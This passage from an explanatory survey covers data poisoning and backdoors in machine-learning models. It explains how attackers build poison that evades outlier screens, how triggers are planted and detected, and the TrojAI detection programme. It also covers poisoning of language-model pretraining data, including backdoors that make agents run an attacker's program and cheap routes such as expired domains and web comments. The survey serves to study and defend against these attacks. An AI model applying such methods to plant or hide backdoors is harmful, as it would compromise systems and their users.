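The last three screens are vulnerable to clusters. For example, six copies of a bizarre message each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour screen does not flag them. The SVD screen uses the same principle as the original Abilene monitor and has the same weakness. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common types of linear classifier, an attacker can use copies of just two planted points, one in each class, to produce any model that he could produce with many different points, as long as each class's permitted region is convex (it has no holes or dents). He can make small random changes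 to the copies to stop the defender from simply deleting duplicates.

The distance and slab screens are harder to distort, because 3% of the data can't move a class average very far. The attacker instead treats their limits as constraints and searches for the most damaging points inside them. To pass the loss screen as well, he works backwards:

1. Choose a bad model that the defender could plausibly end up with. Koh and colleagues found candidates by training on the clean data plus test examples with reversed labels.
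2. Search for points that pass the screens, fit the bad model well, and pull training towards it.
3. Add copies of those points to the training set.

If the attack works, the defender's model fits the planted points well, so their loss is low and the loss screen keeps them. An older version of the attack without this planning raised the error on Enron to only 10% against the loss screen. One of the new attacks took 27 seconds to find poisoned points that raised the error to 17%.

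The attack's success varied greatly between datasets. The last column gives the highest error that an attack reached regardless of which of the five screens the defender used.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error on clean data | Error after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
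| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

The same researchers had earlier proved that the distance and slab screens together protected the digits at low contamination rates. Koh and colleagues suspect that text is easier to attack because it has more features and its classes are harder to separate, but they leave the question open.

They also tested a heavier penalty on complex models, a defence that Barreno and colleagues had suggested in 2006. When used with the distance screen, the penalty generally made the results worse, because a more constrained model has trouble fitting both the planted and honest examples and makes more mistakes on the honest ones. The penalty sometimes helped the loss screen catch planted examples.

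The attacker in these experiments had the large advantages of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and of choosing the labels. Staff who read and labelled the organisation's mail would probably notice many of his messages, because the attack did not require them to be grammatical. The loss screen greatly reduced the damage when the defender used a training algorithm or loss function that the attacker did not expect. Koh and colleagues also ran the screens one at a time, though they designed the poison to pass all five.

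Even so, the experiments are strong evidence against relying on simple outlier removal. Koh and colleagues doubt that more sophisticated outlier detectors would solve the problem, because an attacker can skew an average using points that each look plausible. They suggest that the weakness comes partly from the training loss, which has no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified points can outweigh many honest ones. A learner that directly minimised the number of mistakes would be much harder to mislead. At α = 2.9%, poisoning could add at most α/(1 − α), or 3 percentage points, to its error on the training data. But finding such a model can be computationally very hard.

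### Sever against the same attacks

The attacks are consistent with the robust-statistics guarantees, because none of the five screens has a guarantee that covers the Enron or IMDB data. Koh and colleagues did not attack Sever but thought somebody should, and they called provable security "the gold standard". Diakonikolas and colleagues then used the new attack method to test Sever on the Enron data. Steinhardt co-wrote both papers.

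When planted messages equaled 1% of the clean data, the worst attack raised Sever's error to 7.3%. The worst errors for the other methods, which included screens for distance, loss and gradient size, ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. When planted messages equaled 3%, two rounds of Sever held the error to 7% or less for 42 of 48 attacks, but one of the other six raised it to 13.5%.

In those six attacks, the first model classified some of the planted messages correctly, so they had no gradient and Sever did not score them as suspicious. After Sever removed the more obvious poison, the next model misclassified the planted messages that Sever had missed, and their scores rose. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six cases. Diakonikolas and colleagues added that round after seeing the failures. A defender who doesn't know which messages are planted would find it harder to tell when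 to stop.

These tests also favour Sever in one respect, because the experimenters generated the poisoned data with a method designed to evade simpler screens and only then chose the settings that hurt Sever most. An attacker who accounted for Sever's scores from the start of the search might find a more damaging attack.

### Stealthy poisoning of regression models

Regression models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class. An attacker can slightly change the numbers in the training data without using an obviously false label. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for regression models. One author worked on it at the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

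Their attacker wants to increase the model's prediction error but is penalised for planted points that would look suspicious under a model trained on clean data. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance. At 1 he cares only about damage and the planted points end up as extreme outliers, while at 0.1 he cares mostly about stealth and they stay close to the honest data. He knows the training data and the type of model but not which defence he faces.

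Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this attack on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. They raised the share of poisoned data in steps from 0% to 45% and tested three defences: Sever, an older robust method called Huber regression, and TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points with the smallest errors. Against the stealthiest attack, most defences made the predictions worse than using no defence. Even against the attack that ignored stealth, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

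The TRIM defence can backfire. As the number of poisoned points grows, they pull the fitted line towards themselves. Eventually the clean points have larger errors than the poisoned ones, so TRIM removes the clean points instead. In one artificial example, this began at a contamination rate of about 24%, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points.

Sever's theorem restricts the honest data and the contamination rate but allows the planted points to be anywhere, so stealth alone does not invalidate its guarantee. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues are therefore not quite right to include Sever among the provable defences whose assumptions, they argue, rarely hold when attackers try to avoid detection. However, the guarantee offers little protection when much of the data is poisoned. In the earlier example with unit variance, planting 30% of the points just 2 units away shifts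 the average by 0.6, more than planting 5% of them 10 units away, and raises the variance to only 1.54. An attacker who has compromised many identical sensors could mount such an attack.

The experiments also put the defences at a disadvantage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set every defence that needs a removal rate to discard 40% of the data, whatever the level of contamination. If 5% of the points are poisoned, such a defence discards at least 37% of the clean ones. They also report each defence's benefit as a percentage of the error without it. A stealthy attack causes less error to begin with, so a small loss of accuracy from discarding clean data can appear as a large percentage increase in error.

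Their own defence, BayesClean, does not require an estimate of the contamination rate. It fits a Bayesian regression model, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects points that fall too far outside the expected range. Poisoned data that disagree with the clean data make the predictions less certain and widen the range, so BayesClean is less likely than TRIM to discard clean points as contamination increases. It did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, and about as well as they did against cruder attacks at low contamination. Another method, DUTI, also did well on three of the four datasets, but it requires a small set of trusted data. BayesClean has not been tested against an adaptive attacker, who could use the width of its range to decide where to place poisoned points.

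## Finding planted triggers in training sets and trained models

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to do well on ordinary data, because people are unlikely to use a model that does badly. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted several backdoors in classifiers for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each class. In one experiment they changed one pixel near the bottom right to grey in each of 500 pictures of planes, labelled the pictures "bird" and added them to the training set, where they made up about 1% of the images. The resulting network classified 92.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. But it classified 89.8% of planes with the grey pixel as birds, while the clean network did so for only 1.2%.

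Held-out accuracy and validation loss can't reveal this backdoor, because none of the held-out images has the pixel. RONI fails for the same reason. Screens that discard badly fitted examples fail because the network learns to associate the pixel with "bird" and so fits the planted images well. Tran and colleagues found that several methods for training on data with outliers, including Sever, couldn't reliably detect the planted images either, probably because well-fitted examples have small gradients.

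Triggers can also be planted in models that process program code, not just in image models. In the 2025 paper *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, every attack succeeded 100% of the time even when only 1% of the data was poisoned, and the poisoned models looked good enough that developers might prefer them to clean ones.

### Spectral signatures

To label the planted planes as birds, the network has to rely on the grey pixel. A difference that is tiny in the image therefore becomes large in the network's representation. Tran and colleagues look for it there:

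1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Take one class at a time. Record the representation of every image with that label in one of the network's later layers, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, called the top singular vector.
4. Score each image by its squared component along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected. Then train a new network from scratch.

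This method applies the robust-statistics filter for directions of unusually large variance once within each class. It found nothing in the raw pixels, because bird photographs differ in far more than one pixel. In the representation, adding the planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along the direction of greatest variance, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

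Tran and colleagues also proved when the method works. Suppose planted images make up a share β of a class, and neither the planted nor the honest representations have variance above σ² in any direction. The scores separate the two groups, apart from a fraction β of each at most, if the distance between the group averages is at least

σ√(6/β).

The required separation between the planted and honest images grows as the planted group shrinks, from about 8σ with 500 planted images and 5,000 honest ones to about 25σ with only 50 planted images. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will separate the groups this far, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

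The main experiments used eight combinations of classes and triggers, each with 250 and then 500 planted images. One round removed every planted image in nine of the 16 cases. In the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the trigger worked at most one percentage point more often than on a network trained without poisoned data. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to make the clean images more varied.

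The method also removes clean images. If the defender expects up to 500 poisoned images and doesn't know which class the attacker chose, step 5 removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean. The retrained CIFAR-10 networks were still 92% to 93% accurate, but accuracy might drop more for a class with few examples.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, proposed by Bryant Chen and colleagues in 2018, also examines one class at a time, using the representations of a network trained on the suspect data. The defender compresses each representation to a few numbers and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the class into two groups. The idea is that the network recognises honest birds by their features and planted planes by the trigger, so the two should fall into different groups.

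K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. A clean class tends to split into groups of similar size, while poison usually forms a smaller and more distinct group. A slower check is to train a new network without the suspect group and use it to classify the images in that group. If it classifies most of the images labeled "bird" as planes, those labels are probably false. Chen and colleagues reported nearly perfect separation on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews.

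The retraining check depends on the labels being wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the new network may well agree with the planted labels, so the defender has to rely on the size and shape of the groups.

### Attacks that make the groups overlap

Both methods work only if the poisoned examples form a distinct group. The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) prevents this. Each poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of the target class, has the correct label and doesn't show the trigger. The attacker adjusts its pixels slightly so that a network represents it much like a triggered image from another class.

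The experimenters tested spectral signatures on this attack with 100 poisoned images in the target class and specified which class to check. For most pairs of classes, none of the poisoned images were among the 135 highest-scoring ones. At best, the detector found almost half of the poisoned images.

SPECTRE is a more sensitive version of the spectral signatures detector. It uses robust methods to estimate the average and variance of the honest data and combines several directions into one score.

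Qi and colleagues later made the groups overlap even with visible triggers. Their attack adds some images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone, and the representations of poisoned and clean images move closer together.

Newer detectors examine gradients inside the network or change the training procedure to keep clean and poisoned examples apart. Like SPECTRE, they depend on a model that has learned from the poisoned data.

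### Backdoors made only of false labels

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested whether this dependence is the main weakness. They used an attack called FLIP, which changes the labels but not the training images. It suits, for example, an attacker who works for a labelling company.

In FLIP, the attacker first trains models on data with an ordinary backdoor and records how their parameters change during training. The attacker then searches for labels that would make the parameters of a model trained on clean images change in the same way, and changes the labels for which the search most strongly favours a wrong answer. Dey and Islam changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, which made a network classify 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points.

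They then applied the same simple test to different representations, counting how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours had a different label. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In an attack that made dogs look like cats, the AUC was 0.546 with the poisoned network's representation and 0.967 with that of DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. It was 0.995 with a network of the same design as the poisoned one but trained on the correct labels. The poisoned network did badly because it had fitted the false labels, which moved the mislabelled images closer to their new class in its representation.

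Dey and Islam's best detector compares each image's DINOv2 representation with the average for every class, and marks the image as suspect if it matches another class's average better than that of its own class. They deleted the suspect images and retrained the network.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
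| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Class averages on DINOv2 | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages on DINOv2 | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Even a clean network classifies 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats, so the last defence removed most of that backdoor but not all of it. The truck attack is easier to detect because no truck in the training set has mostly deer as neighbours, so every truck relabelled as a deer looks out of place. But 265 of the dogs have mostly cats as neighbours, and an attacker can relabel those as cats without making them look out of place.

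To catch 90% of the false labels in the truck attack, the older detectors also had to delete thousands of clean images. SPECTRE deleted 8,555, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145, while the class-average test deleted 69. In the dog attack, neither SPECTRE nor spectral signatures reached 90% even after deleting half of every class. SPECTRE was roughly competitive there when it was given the class the attacker had targeted, which a defender wouldn't know.

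Switching to DINOv2 doesn't help every detector. On the dog attack, activation clustering's AUC within the target class fell from 0.903 to 0.122, far worse than guessing. Once activation clustering has selected a class, it ignores labels and relies on structure that the poisoned network created by learning the backdoor. DINOv2's features lack that structure because DINOv2 never learned the backdoor.

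An adaptive attacker could also defeat the class-average test. When the attacker avoided labels that the test would flag, the test found 1.4% of the changes in the dog attack. The cruder neighbour test found 58.5% of the same changes. In separate retraining experiments, however, switching to a test that the attacker hadn't planned for did not produce a safer model. The study covers one dataset, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2 already classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy, and a defender with medical scans or satellite pictures may not have a model that classifies them as accurately.

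### Reconstructing the trigger from a finished model

An organisation that buys a model may never see the training data. It can still search for an input pattern that makes the model behave as if it had a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, does this with some clean images and the model itself. It places a pattern d on an image x through a mask m, whose entries range from 0 (leave the pixel alone) to 1 (replace it):

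x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

For each class t, the defender then searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·(sum of the entries of m)

over the clean images. The first term rewards patterns that make the model answer t, and the second keeps the mask small. Changing a clean model's answer usually requires altering many pixels, but a backdoor provides a shortcut.

Suppose the search on a ten-class model gives masks of 9, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85 pixels (invented numbers). The median is 71 and the median absolute deviation is 7. Neural Cleanse multiplies the deviation by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and flags a class whose mask is more than two of these scaled deviations below the median. The nine-pixel mask is about six below, so the defender would suspect a backdoor in that class and have a rough picture of its trigger.

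The method assumes that the trigger is small and that most classes have none. Dey and Islam's trigger is a faint wave over 951 of an image's 1,024 pixels, so a search for small masks could easily miss it. The search also improves the pattern in small steps, which is hard to do with text because there is nothing halfway between two words. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes a method called PICCOLO that avoids this problem by using a continuous representation of words.

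A reconstructed trigger can also be hard for people to recognise. In a competition on image classifiers, a method called FEUD reconstructed each trigger, wrote a description of it and used an image generator to redraw it. Survey participants then had to pick the real trigger from eight options. For a clownfish patch, 92% of them chose correctly, but for a wood-grain style applied to the whole image, only 5% did, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

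### TrojAI, 2019 to 2026

IARPA, the intelligence research agency, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started the research in 2020. It wanted a tool that could examine a finished model and detect a planted backdoor, which the programme called a trojan. Agencies often get models from contractors or public repositories and know little about the training data, so TrojAI included only limited work on finding poisoned examples in datasets. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors.

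The chip designer Arm, the contractor Peraton, the research institute SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley each led a team that built detectors. NIST ran the tests with help from Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and Sandia National Laboratories. In each round, NIST released some models for training detectors and kept others hidden. Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it offline on the hidden models. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. Because teams could submit about every 12 hours and improve by trial and error, NIST held back another set of models to check whether they had merely adapted to the test.

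The organisers built 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The last column gives the AUC of the ICSI team's detector in the seven rounds for which the team reported results. These are not always the best scores on the leaderboard.

| Kind of model | First round | Models built | AUC of ICSI's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2020 | 6,790 | Not reported |
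| Language tasks | 2021 | 6,882 | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 2022 | 918 | 0.75 |
| Cybersecurity | 2022 | 2,568 | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2023 | 1,912 | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 194 | Not reported |

Without running the model, ICSI's detector summarises the weights in each layer with statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and singular values. It then trains an ordinary classifier on summaries of models that NIST has marked as clean or backdoored. The method is fast on small models, taking less than an hour in six of the seven rounds, but it took 34 hours on the object detectors.

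This approach worked less well as models grew. A large network has many weights that its task hardly needs, and a backdoor can spread across them in changes too small to stand out. Defenders also had fewer examples to learn from. The first round, in 2020, provided 1,000 training models, while the first round on large language models, in 2024, provided 12. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially for the larger models, though it takes much more computation.

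Four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0 in that 2024 round, but the result is less impressive than it looks. The hidden set had only 12 models, which the organisers had made by further training existing public models. They acknowledge that this makes detection much easier, because the defender can compare the suspect model with the original. Every trigger also had to work more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely, and the worst detector was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, by contrast, weaker triggers had lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

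False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Detectors often flagged clean models that were bad at recognising some class or that an ordinary evasion input could fool. The organisers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to evasion so that backdoors would be easier to distinguish from these flaws. Models from public repositories may not have been trained as carefully, so the false-positive rate on these models could be higher.

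Some clean models had flaws that worked just like backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For instance, a model trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers this shortcut can exploit it without planting anything.

The final report also notes that detectors tended to overfit to one round and that image methods usually needed a lot of work before they could handle text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, but the gain from combining varied on the models NIST had held back. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or a turn in a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. It recommends checks at every stage, from data sources to monitoring in use. The researchers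 also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack, which is mildly reassuring but covers only backdoors that these detectors could find.

### Two arguments against a general detector

Natural trojans raise the question of whether a planted trigger differs from a natural feature at all. Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that there is no difference without further assumptions about the data. The group included Mądry, who had helped develop spectral signatures.

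The organisation's mail collection might contain 50 messages labelled legitimate that include the phrase "docket 7741", from which the filter learns that the phrase indicates legitimate mail. That association is useful if a supplier prints the phrase on every invoice, but it is a backdoor if a spammer sent the messages. The 50 messages could be identical in both cases, so no algorithm that sees only the training set can distinguish them. Kearns and Li's limit on contamination also relies on two situations that look the same.

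Every working detector therefore relies on an assumption about triggers. Spectral signatures relies on poisoned examples forming a separate group, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning that examples containing it affect the model's answers on one another more than the examples in any natural group do. They built a detector with a guarantee under that condition. An attacker could try to evade it by planting a weaker trigger, but that trigger might work less often. A defender can also look outside the training set, for example by calling the supplier to ask about the docket number.

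Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues identified a different kind of limit on detection in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The attacker trains the model, delivers it finished, and can use cryptography to hide the backdoor.

Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it, and changes its answer if they do. A tester without the key can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This assumes signatures are hard to forge, as much of internet security does, and that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. Someone who can inspect the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures.

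The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It covers only certain simple models that process their inputs with randomly chosen numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from an altered distribution, and distinguishing it from the proper one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The result rules out an efficient detector that works on every model. It doesn't show that poisoned training sets are undetectable, because the attack doesn't require poisoned data, and it doesn't cover the deep networks in the TrojAI rounds.

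A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor that he can't detect, and Reese and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as support for trying. TrojAI tested this in its last rounds and scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success that it removed by the share of the model's ability that it preserved. A repair that cuts a trigger's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best score for large language models in the leaderboard table reproduced in the final report was 0.52. Repairs also tend to make a clean model slightly worse, and the defender still can't be certain afterwards that the backdoor is gone.

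## Screening web text used to train language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token in a stretch of text. Developers copy most of the training text from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They run it through automatic filters and train on what is left, which can be billions of pages that nobody has read. Developers call this first stage pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, they use less data, chosen more carefully, to turn the model into an assistant.

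Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can try to poison a language model's training data without access to the developer's systems. Many of the methods that work for a spam filter or an image classifier don't work on web text. Spectral signatures and activation clustering examine one class at a time, and web text has no classes. It also has no labels, so a screen can't look for wrong ones. RONI would have to retrain the model for every page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, needed about nine hours on four H100 servers to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. At that speed, testing a million pages one at a time would take more than 1,000 years.

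### What an attacker could buy in 2023

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get bad data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten image collections, most with captions. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, the publishers of such collections often release only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from the original sites.

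An image can therefore change between the day the publisher lists it and the day somebody downloads it. Some of the sites had also let their domain names lapse, so anyone could buy them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively. They bought a few domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

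Wikipedia had a similar weakness. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, so a snapshot can preserve a malicious edit that volunteers remove soon afterward. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, although they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one.

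They also looked for signs that somebody had already exploited expired domains in two of the image collections. The only suspicious case was a domain trader who answered every request with an advertisement.

### About 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker may need very little text to poison a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, because larger models need more training text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. These documents taught the model to write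 gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

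The contamination rate α is therefore a poor measure of this threat. A larger training set helps the attacker by offering more places to plant poisoned documents. A filter that removes 90% of them may be enough against an attacker who plants 1,000, since 100 would remain and attacks with 100 failed in these experiments. It would not be enough against an attacker who plants 5,000, since 500 would remain.

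Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, the behaviours tested were simple, and the largest model was far smaller than leading commercial ones. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

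Nor does a fixed count govern every kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the general loss of quality when part of the training text is corrupted. They compared each poisoned model with a clean twin on ordinary text and found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·α^p,

where C and p are constants fitted to the results. This damage depends on the share of bad text. At a comparable stage of training, both constants were larger for larger models. A larger C means more damage at a given rate, while a larger p means that the damage falls faster as the rate drops.

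The fitted p was surprising because it was not a whole number. A clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small change to its parameters should raise the loss in proportion to the square of the change. If the effect of poison is smooth, p should be 2, and doubling the poison should quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues prove this and suggest that rare but very informative examples break the smoothness. They show this exactly in a simplified model, but it remains a hypothesis for language models.

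### Whether the effect survives post-training

Experiments from 2026 give mixed answers to the question that the 250-document study left open. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that act as agents, carrying out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made them run an attacker's program. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and then put each model through three stages of clean post-training.

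The backdoor survived, and it was strongest in the largest model. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the model with 4 billion parameters issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. A trigger made of rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model.

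These experiments do not replicate the 250-document result. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they did not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the training set grows. Their main dose of poison was about 100 million tokens, some 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. However, the largest model still issued the command in some cases when poison made up only 0.0005% of the text, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's dose.

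Graf and colleagues planted a bias, such as a preference for one carmaker over another, instead of a backdoor. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, their largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to less than three. Larger models kept less of the bias, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor.

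One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions but rarely affects a behaviour that needs a trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The backdoor had worked more than 90% of the time when 2% of the examples were poisoned. The same kind of training hardly affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor. The experiments differ in when the poison entered, what behaviour it trained and how the researchers measured success, so a developer can't count on post-training to remove a backdoor.

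### Hashes and records of origin

The earliest chance to catch poisoned data is when it is collected. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A dataset's publisher can record a hash for each image when first collecting it. A user who later downloads the image recalculates the hash and discards the image if the codes differ.

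Carlini and colleagues proposed this check to the publishers of the datasets they had studied, and six of those datasets now come with hashes. The researchers also added the check to the most popular download tool. It stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the images, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Site owners often resize and recompress images, which changes their hashes. A looser hash that tolerates such changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it.

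For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying a snapshot's release while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that volunteers catch about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave about a fifth as many in the snapshot as a five-minute delay. Patient attackers could still target neglected articles or make changes that look correct to an editor.

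A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since the publisher collected it. If the page was already malicious then, the hash will still match. Common Crawl is even harder to screen because it has no verified first version to compare against, and honest pages change constantly. Provenance records are useful there mainly because a developer who finds one bad document can use its source site and collection date to look for others.

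### Source reputation and the Pravda network

A developer can also block sites with a bad reputation or give more weight to sites with a good one. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this systematically for the whole web. Expired domains attract attackers because other people still trust the names. Reputation also applies to a whole site, while an attacker may control only the comments under an article. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text, flag pages that let anyone post without logging in, and compare copies of a page over time to spot newly added text. They did not test these measures.

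A reputation filter might help against the Pravda network, a real group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing millions of articles a year. The sites attracted few human readers, so the group suspected that they were meant for AI systems and called the practice "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

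Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. They attributed the references to "data voids", questions on which reputable sources have published little, which leaves a chatbot few pages to use other than those spreading the rumour.

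The choice of questions explains at least part of the difference. NewsGuard based its prompts on false claims that the network was known to have spread, and some prompts assumed the claims were true or asked for help spreading them. The resulting rate measures how chatbots perform in bad conditions and is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the later study was small, and its low average doesn't rule out serious problems with particular topics.

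Neither study shows that Pravda articles changed a model during training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a link to a Pravda page is better evidence that the search found the page than that the model had learned from it. Data voids and deliberate manipulation are also compatible explanations, since a propagandist could choose neglected subjects because a few pages would make up a large share of what's written about them. The network may well have intended to influence AI systems, but the evidence that it poisoned their training is weak. Blocking its known domains would be an easy precaution for both training data and search results, but it wouldn't fill the data voids or stop new domains.

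### Deduplication and quality filters

After collecting web pages, developers remove duplicates and filter the text for quality. Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attacker's comment would survive these steps. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, then replaced real comments with planted text in their own copies, without posting anything on live sites. They used the filters from Dolma 3, an openly published training collection.

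| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to post comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, which is feasible with automation. The real number could be higher, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't show.

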